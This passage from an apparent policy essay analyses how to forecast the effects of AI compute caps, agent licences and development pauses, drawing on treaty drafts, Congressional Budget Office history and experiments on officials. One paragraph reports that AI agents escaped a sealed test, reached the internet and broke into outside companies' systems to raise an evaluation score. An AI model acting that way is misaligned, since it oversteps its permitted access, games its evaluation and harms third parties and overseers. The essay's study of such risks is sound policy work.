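Training compute is the obvious candidate because it is measurable in principle, it drives much of AI progress, and a compute cap would act on it directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for independent stress tests of the influential compute-based forecasting models, and re-scoring could be one of them. If a modeller expected compute to double four times and a capability score to rise by 20 points, but compute doubled only twice and the score rose by 10, the modeller was right that each doubling would add 5 points.

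If the score had risen by 20 points after only two doublings, it would be harder to tell whether the modeller had misjudged the effect of compute or developers had found better algorithms. Climate scientists can add up carbon dioxide, methane and soot in the same unit, but AI has no common unit for chips, algorithms, the number of agents in use and the quality of safeguards.

A more basic difference is that a law such as a carbon tax does not change how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. A compute cap, however, could change the gain from each doubling of compute, as the Lucas critique predicts.

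A partial version of this is already possible for some outcomes. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. An examiner will be able to compare the actual figure with the forecast for whichever scenario came true. Deciding which one came true will be harder, because AI could advance rapidly in software and slowly in robotics. Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their economic survey and defined the true one as whichever a panel of experts would judge the best match, a kind of judgement that measuring emissions does not require.

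Even when the input is measured well, a forecast of a rare outcome is hard to check. In the biological-risk study, examiners know that AI has passed the virology test, so the forecast to check is an epidemic risk of 1.5 percent a year instead of 0.3 percent. But a decade without an epidemic would be likely at either rate. The chance would be 86 percent at the higher rate and 97 percent at the lower.

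## Compute caps, agent licences and pauses as forecasting questions

A forecaster needs more detail than the words "compute cap" provide, and by late 2026 several proposals specified thresholds, waiting times and inspectors. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US AI legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

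### A compute cap

The most detailed text for a compute cap is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would then join. The treaty would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

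The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. The 10^24 limit is severe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 in 2025. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

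Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $500,000, into a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Someone who linked 50 hidden clusters of that size could reach it in a month, which is presumably why the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

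A usable question might be: if the United States and China bring this text into force on 1 January 2028, what is the probability that anyone in the world trains an AI that scores at least S on the Epoch Capabilities Index before 2038? The legislator's staff would choose S beforehand. They would need a separate forecast of how likely a catastrophe would be if such an AI were trained.

The treaty's full text matters because it also lets a technical body change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either government, and lets either country leave with 12 months' notice. A forecast for the treaty therefore has to allow for the chance that it collapses in 2030.

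#### The speed of better algorithms

Suppose a score of S requires 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best models have. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the first grows h-fold a year and the second a-fold, the wait in years is

t = ln 1,000 / ln(h × a)

In the past, training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year and algorithms became about threefold more efficient. With those rates, and a cap that simply freezes training compute at today's level, the results are:

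| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years until S |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12-fold | 2.8 |
| Cap, with algorithms improving as before | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Cap that also slows algorithms | 1.5-fold | 17 |

The cap causes a delay of three and a half years in the second row and 14 in the third. The two theories behind these rows differ only in whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms when they can't train bigger models. For a question with a ten-year deadline, the second row implies a yes and the third a no. A Predictor that gave the two theories even odds would answer 50 percent, though neither theory implies that number.

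The treaty's threshold lengthens these waits because it is below today's level of training compute. Making up for a tenfold cut would take another 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, or 5.7 years at 1.5-fold.

The speed of algorithmic progress also determines how long inspectors could enforce the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the clusters that inspectors must find shrink to a third of their size each year. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so in roughly four years a single home computer could run what takes 16 H100s today. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, that would take about a decade.

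#### Evidence on whether a cap slows algorithms

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the slower rate. It attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may be a side effect of growing compute. In the extreme case, where a cap wiped out 88 percent of each year's progress (measured in logarithms), algorithms would improve by only 14 percent a year and S would be 52 years away.

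Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty draft, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimated how much computing power their inventors had needed. Half would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2.

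Still, if all 36 innovations had mattered equally, losing half of them would slow progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year and double the wait for S from 6.3 to 12.6 years. Barnett also found that the requirements of the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so a fixed cap would probably rule out more innovations over time.

The two studies can both be right, because Barnett studied what it takes to discover an innovation and the other study measured how much an innovation helps at each scale. An innovation could take little compute to discover but help mainly in huge training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, researchers under a cap might turn to algorithms that work at small scale, and we can't estimate from past data how many of those exist.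 This is an instance of the Lucas critique and a good reason for a wide forecast.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also bans research that would make training much more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so the forecast depends on whether governments can stop those people from doing it. The closest data come from efforts to control nuclear weapons research, such as the secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

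#### What a predictor could learn by 2028

A predictor would have the benchmark scores of published models, estimates of their training compute and the history of arms treaties. But it would lack good data on how fast capabilities improve when the training budget is held fixed at different levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies this gap and leaves it to future work.

The Predictor could fill the gap without a treaty by forecasting how much the best score among models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP will rise by the end of 2028, and the same for models below 10^22. Rapid gains at both sizes would support the theory that a cap would provide only a few years of delay. The check is flawed because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, so some of the gains would depend on training runs that a cap would prevent.

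#### Caps on something other than training runs

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of each company's computing power that goes to research that makes AI more capable. The cap would be 15 percent from January 2027, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company today. They estimate, without much confidence in the details, that the cap would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

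A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to its old level after about a year.

Under this plan, companies would log and classify every computing job, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every kind of slowdown needs such disclosures, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The disclosures would also give forecasters quick feedback. The Predictor could forecast each company's research share for the next quarter, and examiners could score the forecast a few months later.

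OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity limit covers both chips and algorithms, so the dispute about algorithms would matter much less. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) objects that developers could game it. A model that never predicted the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses improvements made after the first stage of training.

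### An agent licence

Current licensing ideas mostly cover powerful models in general, whether or not they act as agents. In the most prominent, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, sets out principles for a US law on the most advanced models. The government, or organisations it licenses, would test these models, and the government could block their release as well as their training or use inside a company. Amodei does not call this a licence, but a developer that must pass a test to proceed is in much the same position as one that needs a permit. The middle tier of the treaty draft is stricter, since both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

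*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A law that required a licence only for selling agents to customers would not have applied to this test, but one that required a licence for building them might have.

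One possible question is: if Congress requires a federal licence, from 1 January 2028, for any AI system that acts on computers for more than an hour without human approval, how many times in 2029 will an AI agent break into a computer system in the United States without the owner's permission? A developer could avoid the licence requirement by having the agent ask its user to click "continue" every 59 minutes. Any other threshold would have a similar problem because agency comes in degrees, so the forecast has to account for products designed to stay just below the threshold.

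The forecast depends as much on the pass mark as on the definition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. Under the same statute, one agency might approve 95 percent of applications and another 20 percent, so the staff would need to write the criteria into the question or ask for a separate forecast under each kind of agency.

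#### Open-weight models and movement abroad

Anyone can download an open-weight model and turn it into an agent with a short program that lets it run commands. A regulator could refuse to license the developer's next model, but could not recall the copies already on people's computers. Customers could also switch to services in countries that don't require a licence.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. American businesses give agents 100 million tasks a year. Licensable domestic services handle 80 million of these and cause one serious incident per million tasks. Foreign services and self-run open-weight agents handle the other 20 million and cause two per million. That makes 120 incidents. The licence then halves the rate at domestic services:

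| Share of domestic work that moves to unlicensed agents | Incidents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| One quarter | 110 |
| One third | 120 |
| One half | 140 |

The licence makes the agents it covers twice as safe in every row, but it does harm overall if more than a third of the work moves to agents it doesn't cover. A predictor would have to estimate how readily customers switch, which depends on how good open-weight agents are in 2029.

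#### Records from other industries

Licensing of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power has produced decades of data. Drug regulators' records include how long approval takes, how many applicants fail and how often an approved drug later turns out to be harmful. Sometimes the results of different countries' decisions can also be compared. West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide in 1957, but the US regulator never approved it as a sedative. Thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs in West Germany and elsewhere, but very few in the United States.

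Regulators also license unsafe products by mistake. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. A forecaster should assume that some licensed AI agents will be dangerous. Nuclear power is closest to AI in one respect. Its major accidents are so rare that its records contain far more information about the cost and delay of licensing than about the accidents licensing prevented.

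These records are probably a good guide to procedure, such as how long applicants wait and whether small firms give up, but a poorer guide to how much a licence would reduce the risk from AI. A pill stays the same after a regulator approves it, while developers constantly update an agent and customers connect it to new tools. People can also download and copy software, so a licence may be harder to enforce for an agent than for an airliner. Licensing laws also tend to follow disasters, so their history has the same confounding problem as that of other safety laws.

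#### A check across states

The chance to check a licence forecast soon may depend on whether US states can pass their own AI laws, which some proposals would prevent. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. If some states required licences and others did not, the Predictor could forecast what share of businesses in each state would be running open-weight agents a year later, and surveys could be used to check the forecasts.

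Incident counts would be a less reliable check. A licence would probably require developers to report incidents, so reports could rise while actual incidents fell. Examiners could instead count the break-ins that victims report.

### A pause

Proposed slowdowns in AI development range from two weeks to decades. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement, which gave the debate its slogan, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. It does not propose a pause, so forecasters could at most predict whether having those tools would make a later slowdown more likely or more effective.

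In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new, significantly more capable frontier model to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

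Other proposals would halt AI development. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. The MIRI treaty could last for decades.

For the waiting period, the question might be: if US law imposes a 90-day wait from July 2027 on any model that scores at least five points above its developer's previous best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which month will AI first match the best human AI researchers? The five-point threshold replaces Amodei's "significantly greater", which is too vague for a forecaster to use. It also gives developers an incentive to improve their models by fewer than five points at a time to avoid the wait.

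#### How much time a wait buys

While a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers can still use the previous one, so it loses only the difference between the two. Suppose its researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In 90 days with the old model, they do what would take 81 days with the new one, a loss of nine days. If the new model would have raised their speed from two to four times, the company would lose 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect in ordinary times and much more once AI starts to accelerate its own development, which may already be happening. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

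Lifland gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model, and stresses that the ones for the longer wait are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. In the model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

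#### Stored-up progress

A six-week delay can shrink to three days because research continues during the postponement. The same could happen in a longer pause. Suppose a capability is 2.8 years away, as in the earlier example, and governments ban all large training runs for the first year. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they can catch up when the ban ends, and the capability may still arrive after 2.8 years. If work on algorithms also stops for the year, the capability arrives after 3.2 years. It arrives a full year late only if the growth in chips stops too.

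A forecaster needs to know exactly which activities a law would stop. A law that banned training but allowed everything else might look stricter than a cap on research compute but delay dangerous AI by less.

#### What people do with the time

Extra time reduces the risk only if people use it well. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicts that an extra year or two spent on making AI reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If both are right, two years of this work could greatly reduce the risk and still leave it higher than a legislator finds acceptable.

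*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares ways of getting more safety research out of a fixed supply of chips. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same shift reduces it to 14 percent.

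AI still advances on the same dates as before. Gan tested rules that also cut capabilities research, and the best of these improved the result by no more than one percentage point. If this is right, legislators should worry less about the length of a delay than about how much safety research gets done. But Gan's model limits how long a regulator may hold back any capability, so we can't learn much from it about a halt of several decades.

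Anthropic's own slowdown offers some early data. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These figures measure effort, and nobody knows how much risk that effort removed.

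#### How rivals respond

Opponents expect the United States to lose its lead if it slows down. Leavy (2026) calls Amodei's plan a gift to China in the title of the article. The US lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If China kept up its pace, a law that delayed American AI by two to five months would use up much of that lead, and a one-year delay would probably use up all of it.

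Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so months are the wrong measure. Even if the US total stood still, China would need 19 months of fourfold annual growth to match it. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't, or if export controls broke down.

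In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect China to slow down too. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy.

These are rival causal models, and they predict different things that an examiner could observe within two years of a 90-day wait becoming law:

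| Causal model | Prediction |
|---|---|
| China keeps its pace | The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinks by about the length of the delay |
| China depends on American progress | Both countries slow down and the gap stays roughly the same |
| Computing power decides the race | The gap shrinks only if China's share of the world's AI chips grows |

The differences are only a few months, so examiners would need a precise measure of the gap. A 14-day wait would be far too short to detect. The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland about how much time safety requires is even harder to settle. Audits could show that models misbehave less often after a year of extra work, but not whether the same methods would control an AI much more capable than any that exists.

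### How the options compare

| Option | Precedent | Precision | First useful feedback | Dependence on other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on training compute | Arms control, mostly of objects that inspectors can count | High for thresholds, lower for banned research | About two years, from progress in small models | Very high |
| Agent licence | Long records from other industries | Low until the law defines an agent and a pass mark | About a year, if US states differ | Moderate, through foreign and open-weight agents |
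| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Little beyond Anthropic's 14-day trial | High once the law defines a "significantly greater" capability | Months for compliance, two years for rivals' responses | Low at first, rising as the US lead shrinks |
| Halt lasting years | No close match | Depends on which activities stop | Early data on compliance, almost none on risk | Very high |

The waiting period is probably the easiest of these to forecast, because it changes one thing inside a few companies and its main mechanism is simple enough to calculate. It also has the smallest effect. For the treaty or a long halt, a predictor would have to forecast how governments behave over many years as well as how AI progresses, and the benefit it would be trying to estimate is the avoidance of a catastrophe.

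A legislator can adopt more than one of these policies. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has more lasting benefits. A combined policy needs its own forecast because the delays wouldn't simply add up. A company with less computing power for research also loses less by waiting to use its newest model.

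The best single new measurement to fund would probably be the speed of algorithmic progress at a fixed training budget. It would distinguish the theory that a cap causes a delay of three and a half years from the theory that the delay is 14 years. It would also help forecast how soon small developers could build open-weight agents as capable as the licensed ones, and how much progress would be available to developers when a pause ended.

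## What legislators do with forecasts

Even an accurate forecast of a compute cap's effects helps only if legislators understand it and let it influence their votes. The closest existing example of legislators using forecasts this way is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974 to estimate how bills would affect the federal budget. Although the CBO doesn't forecast catastrophes, lawmakers have had half a century to learn how to use and exploit its estimates.

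### An official forecaster of bills

CBO compares each bill with a baseline, which projects what would happen if current law stayed in place. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office* gives the example of a programme that would cost $100 billion over ten years under the baseline and $90 billion under a new bill. CBO would score that bill as saving $10 billion. Legislators therefore get an estimate of the difference between the bill and current law, and they would want the same comparison for a cap.

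These estimates are interventional. CBO's analysts assume that the bill takes effect and work out how people would respond, for example whether farmers would plant different crops. They don't estimate how large the deficit tends to be when Congress passes that kind of bill. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), they take the text as written and do not try to predict how Congress might change the law later, so in effect they intervene on future votes too. Unless the question fixed later politics, the Predictor's forecast for a cap would have to include the chance that the next Congress repeals it.

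The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year and makes no recommendations. Its analysts use the same assumptions across estimates, which it says helps Congress compare the costs of competing proposals. Each estimate is a single amount, not a range (CBO 2025).

### How one estimate fared

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. In November 2017, while Republicans were considering repealing this mandate, CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* estimated that repeal would leave 13 million more people uninsured in 2027 and reduce deficits by about $338 billion over ten years, largely because fewer people would use federal subsidies.

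Fortune (2017) reported that the coverage figure had been a big obstacle for moderate Republicans. Congress abolished the penalty the following month anyway, starting in 2019.

CBO had warned that repealing the individual mandate would probably have smaller effects than it estimated. Its analysts were revising their methods but had not finished in time for the vote, so they published estimates made with the old ones. They were confident only that millions more people would be uninsured and that the deficit would be many billions of dollars lower. Six months later, they cut their estimate of the increase in uninsured people from 13 million to 8.5 million, according to HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won't be as bad for insurance coverage*.

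The predicted direction seems to have been right. In the survey data used by *Changes in Coverage and Cost-Related Delays in Care for Latino Individuals*, the uninsured share of adults rose from 12.3 percent in 2016–2018 to 15.0 percent in 2019, though other things changed that year too. A study by Aparna Soni made a better comparison, between states that imposed their own mandates in 2019 and states that did not. American University's *Repeal of ACA Mandate Linked to Rise in Uninsurance Levels* reports that the chance of becoming newly uninsured rose by 24 percent in states without their own mandate.

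In *The role of nonfinancial factors*, Hong and Hopkins (2026), who both work at CBO, write that CBO had projected a significantly larger response to the mandate's penalty than occurred. They now describe the mandate's effect on take-up, the share of eligible people who enrol, as "very small", which they define as less than one percentage point. The original estimate of 13 million people was about one in twenty Americans under 65.

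CBO misjudged how strongly people respond to a penalty. Comparing the bill with a baseline could not remove this error, because that response was the effect CBO was trying to estimate. A mistake about wages or medical prices would have appeared in both projections and mostly cancelled out. The error about the penalty also made repeal look worse to legislators who cared about coverage and better to those who cared about the deficit.

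Economists could find the mistake because insurance coverage is easy to measure and some states kept a mandate. The effects of a worldwide compute cap would be hard to measure, and there would be no place without the cap to compare against.

### Bills written to suit the forecaster

Estimates shape bills well before the vote. In March 2017, CBO said that an earlier Republican health bill would leave 14 million fewer people insured the next year. National Taxpayers Union's *New report reveals how wrong CBO was about the individual mandate* says that Republicans responded to the backlash by adding provisions to raise enrolment. The Washington Examiner's *Government report reveals CBO was scandalously off in Obamacare estimates*, an opinion piece, claims that CBO's analysis had earlier pushed President Obama to accept the mandate, which he had opposed as a candidate. Both accounts come from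 critics of CBO. If they are right, CBO's exaggeration of the mandate's effect helped put the mandate into the law and later made it harder to remove.

Forecasts can influence bills for the better, since a legislator who learns that a bill would fail ought to rewrite it. But some complain that legislators can also improve the estimate without improving the bill. National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Needs Resources, Reforms to Fulfill Its Role* (2022) says that lawmakers often ask for informal estimates during drafting "to get a favorable score".

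An expiry date can lower a bill's estimated cost. Suppose a tax cut costs $10 billion a year and everyone expects Congress to keep renewing it. If the bill says the cut ends after five years, CBO's ten-year estimate is $50 billion instead of $100 billion, because CBO must take the text as written. Congress's rules can also distort the baseline. National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* (2020) attributes often inaccurate baselines to constraints that Congress has imposed on CBO, and cites programmes and tax breaks that are due to expire.

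The Predictor would be less vulnerable to this trick if it forecast renewals. But it would be easier to exploit in another way, because it could answer thousands of queries overnight. Suppose a legislator's staff write 100 versions of a bill that all carry the same risk, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the lowest forecast will be about 2.5 points too low. If the staff publish only that one, they can claim a benefit nearly as large as the 3.3 points in the three-model example, even if nobody lies and the Predictor is unbiased.

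### What officials do with evidence

Experiments on officials give some idea of how legislators might use a policy forecast. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging one. At a convention for Brazilian municipal leaders, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials had shown to increase payment. About 38 percent of those invited came. The researchers surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the use of such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent.

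So evidence about a policy's effects can change what governments do. But reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, unlike a pause in AI development. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well.

#### Reading the uncertainty

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials revised their estimates towards the result. They revised them more when the study was larger, though the extra revision was probably smaller than it should have been. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

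In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, mostly from development workshops and banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw invented study results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and then assigned probabilities again.

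A rational reader should move from an old estimate towards a new one by the fraction

k = variance of the old estimate / (variance of the old estimate + variance of the new one)

Suppose a legislator thinks a cap would cut the risk by one point, with a standard deviation of one point, and the Predictor forecasts a cut of five points. If the forecast's standard deviation is also one point, the weight k on the forecast is 0.5, and she should expect a cut of three points. If the forecast's standard deviation is three points, k is 0.1, and she should expect a cut of only 1.4 points.

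The participants paid too little attention to this difference. They also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than a rational reader with the same starting beliefs would, and to give ranges 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they began with more confidence despite knowing less about the programmes. Participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. A Predictor has no sample size to report for a worldwide pause, but it could report the small number of comparable policies its forecast draws on.

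#### Responding to the size of an effect

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would spend on each of six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they affected final outcomes or only intermediate ones. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 employees from 22 agencies.

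When a programme's impact rose by 10 percent, the amount these officials would spend on it rose by only about 3.3 percent. Some may have had good reasons for this, such as valuing a new programme for itself. But when Toma and Bell showed two similar programmes side by side, the same rise in impact increased the amount officials would spend by about 5.9 percent. A calculator that converted costs into dollars per person had nearly as large an effect.

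Among these experiments, the side-by-side result best supports giving legislators a forecast for each policy. A single probability is hard to interpret. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 percent, which many people would find terrifying. With two forecasts, a legislator can at least compare 10.2 percent under no new rule with 6.9 percent under a cap.

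None of these experiments tests the claim directly, because no participant saw an AI risk forecast of either kind. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group of officials the overall risk of 9 percent and another group the risk under each policy, with figures that favour the licence. If 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second chose the licence, about 94 officials per group would be enough to detect the difference, roughly the size of Toma and Bell's sample. A third group should see differences between policies that are pure noise, with a clear statement of the uncertainty. If its members voted as confidently as the second group, policy forecasts could do more harm than a single figure.

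#### Disagreement about causes

Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) analysed forecasts and arguments from more than forty years of meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates in *Policy by Committee*. Its members held distinct and lasting beliefs about cause and effect, and so interpreted the same data differently. *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) also traces members' policy disagreements mainly to their beliefs about how the economy works, and less to different forecasts.

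If legislators are like the members of the interest-rate committee, they would probably benefit less from agreeing on a single risk figure than from learning which evidence could distinguish between their causal models. The committee leaned towards members whose models fitted recent data better, but it gets new data on prices and jobs every month. Legislators would wait much longer for evidence about catastrophes.

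### The case against using probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that policymakers should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because forecasters can't justify them to a sceptic. Forecasters can't use past frequencies, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Deduction from theory works for asteroids, where physics connects small, common impacts to large, rare ones, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and expert judgements differ by a factor of 100 or more. The pseudonymous blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on deaths caused by AI so far would tell us about current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

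A forecaster with an excellent track record could still exaggerate small risks a thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart by their results would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, especially if the burdens fall unevenly, and that a speculative probability estimate doesn't provide one. It recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

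#### Replies

The argument about track records is weaker in simulated worlds. There the examiner knows the true probabilities, so Lee and colleagues needed fewer than a thousand questions to detect that language models were exaggerating rare risks. But a forecaster that avoids exaggeration in a simulated city might still exaggerate the risks of AI.

Another reply is that governments cannot avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast, though without a number. A commenter on the essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk should also make them less sure of this claim. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01 or 10 percent, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about whether restrictions would raise or lower it.

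A second reader objected that judging a law requires an estimate of its effects, which a general probability of doom doesn't supply. This supports policy forecasts, but the reader also questioned whether AI has a clear baseline to compare a law with. Companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, so "no safety measures" doesn't describe any realistic future. CBO uses current law as its baseline, and that would work for an AI bill too, as long as legislators remember that the baseline includes whatever companies and other governments would do without the bill.

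Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects. Many policy forecasts, such as how many developers a licensing requirement would drive abroad, are of this kind. Their objection applies fully to the last step, forecasting whether those outcomes would lead to a catastrophe.

#### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests giving policymakers two figures, belief and plausibility, in addition to a probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Judging only by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 33 percent. Belief is 17 percent, because you have firm evidence of a star on one side in six. Plausibility is 67 percent, because up to four of the six sides could have a star. The gap between belief and plausibility is due to ignorance, in this case of the three unseen sides.

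An expert can express a forecast as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A 25 percent risk of catastrophe could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or, if the expert knows almost nothing, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

The same method would help with the hidden-incident and harmful-cap models, which fit the records equally well. If the Predictor gives a 50 percent chance that the cap works, there might be strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. A legislator should probably pay for more research in the second case, but she can't tell from the probability alone which case she is in.

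### Policies that do tolerably in many futures

Some analysts specialise in deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Their best-known method, robust decision-making, starts with a proposed policy and tests it against many possible futures to find where it fails. They then look for a policy that does tolerably in most of those futures, even if it is rarely the best option.

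One common test uses regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result available there. The table takes the three causal models of a compute cap from the earlier example and adds an invented licence (risks in percent, regret in percentage points):

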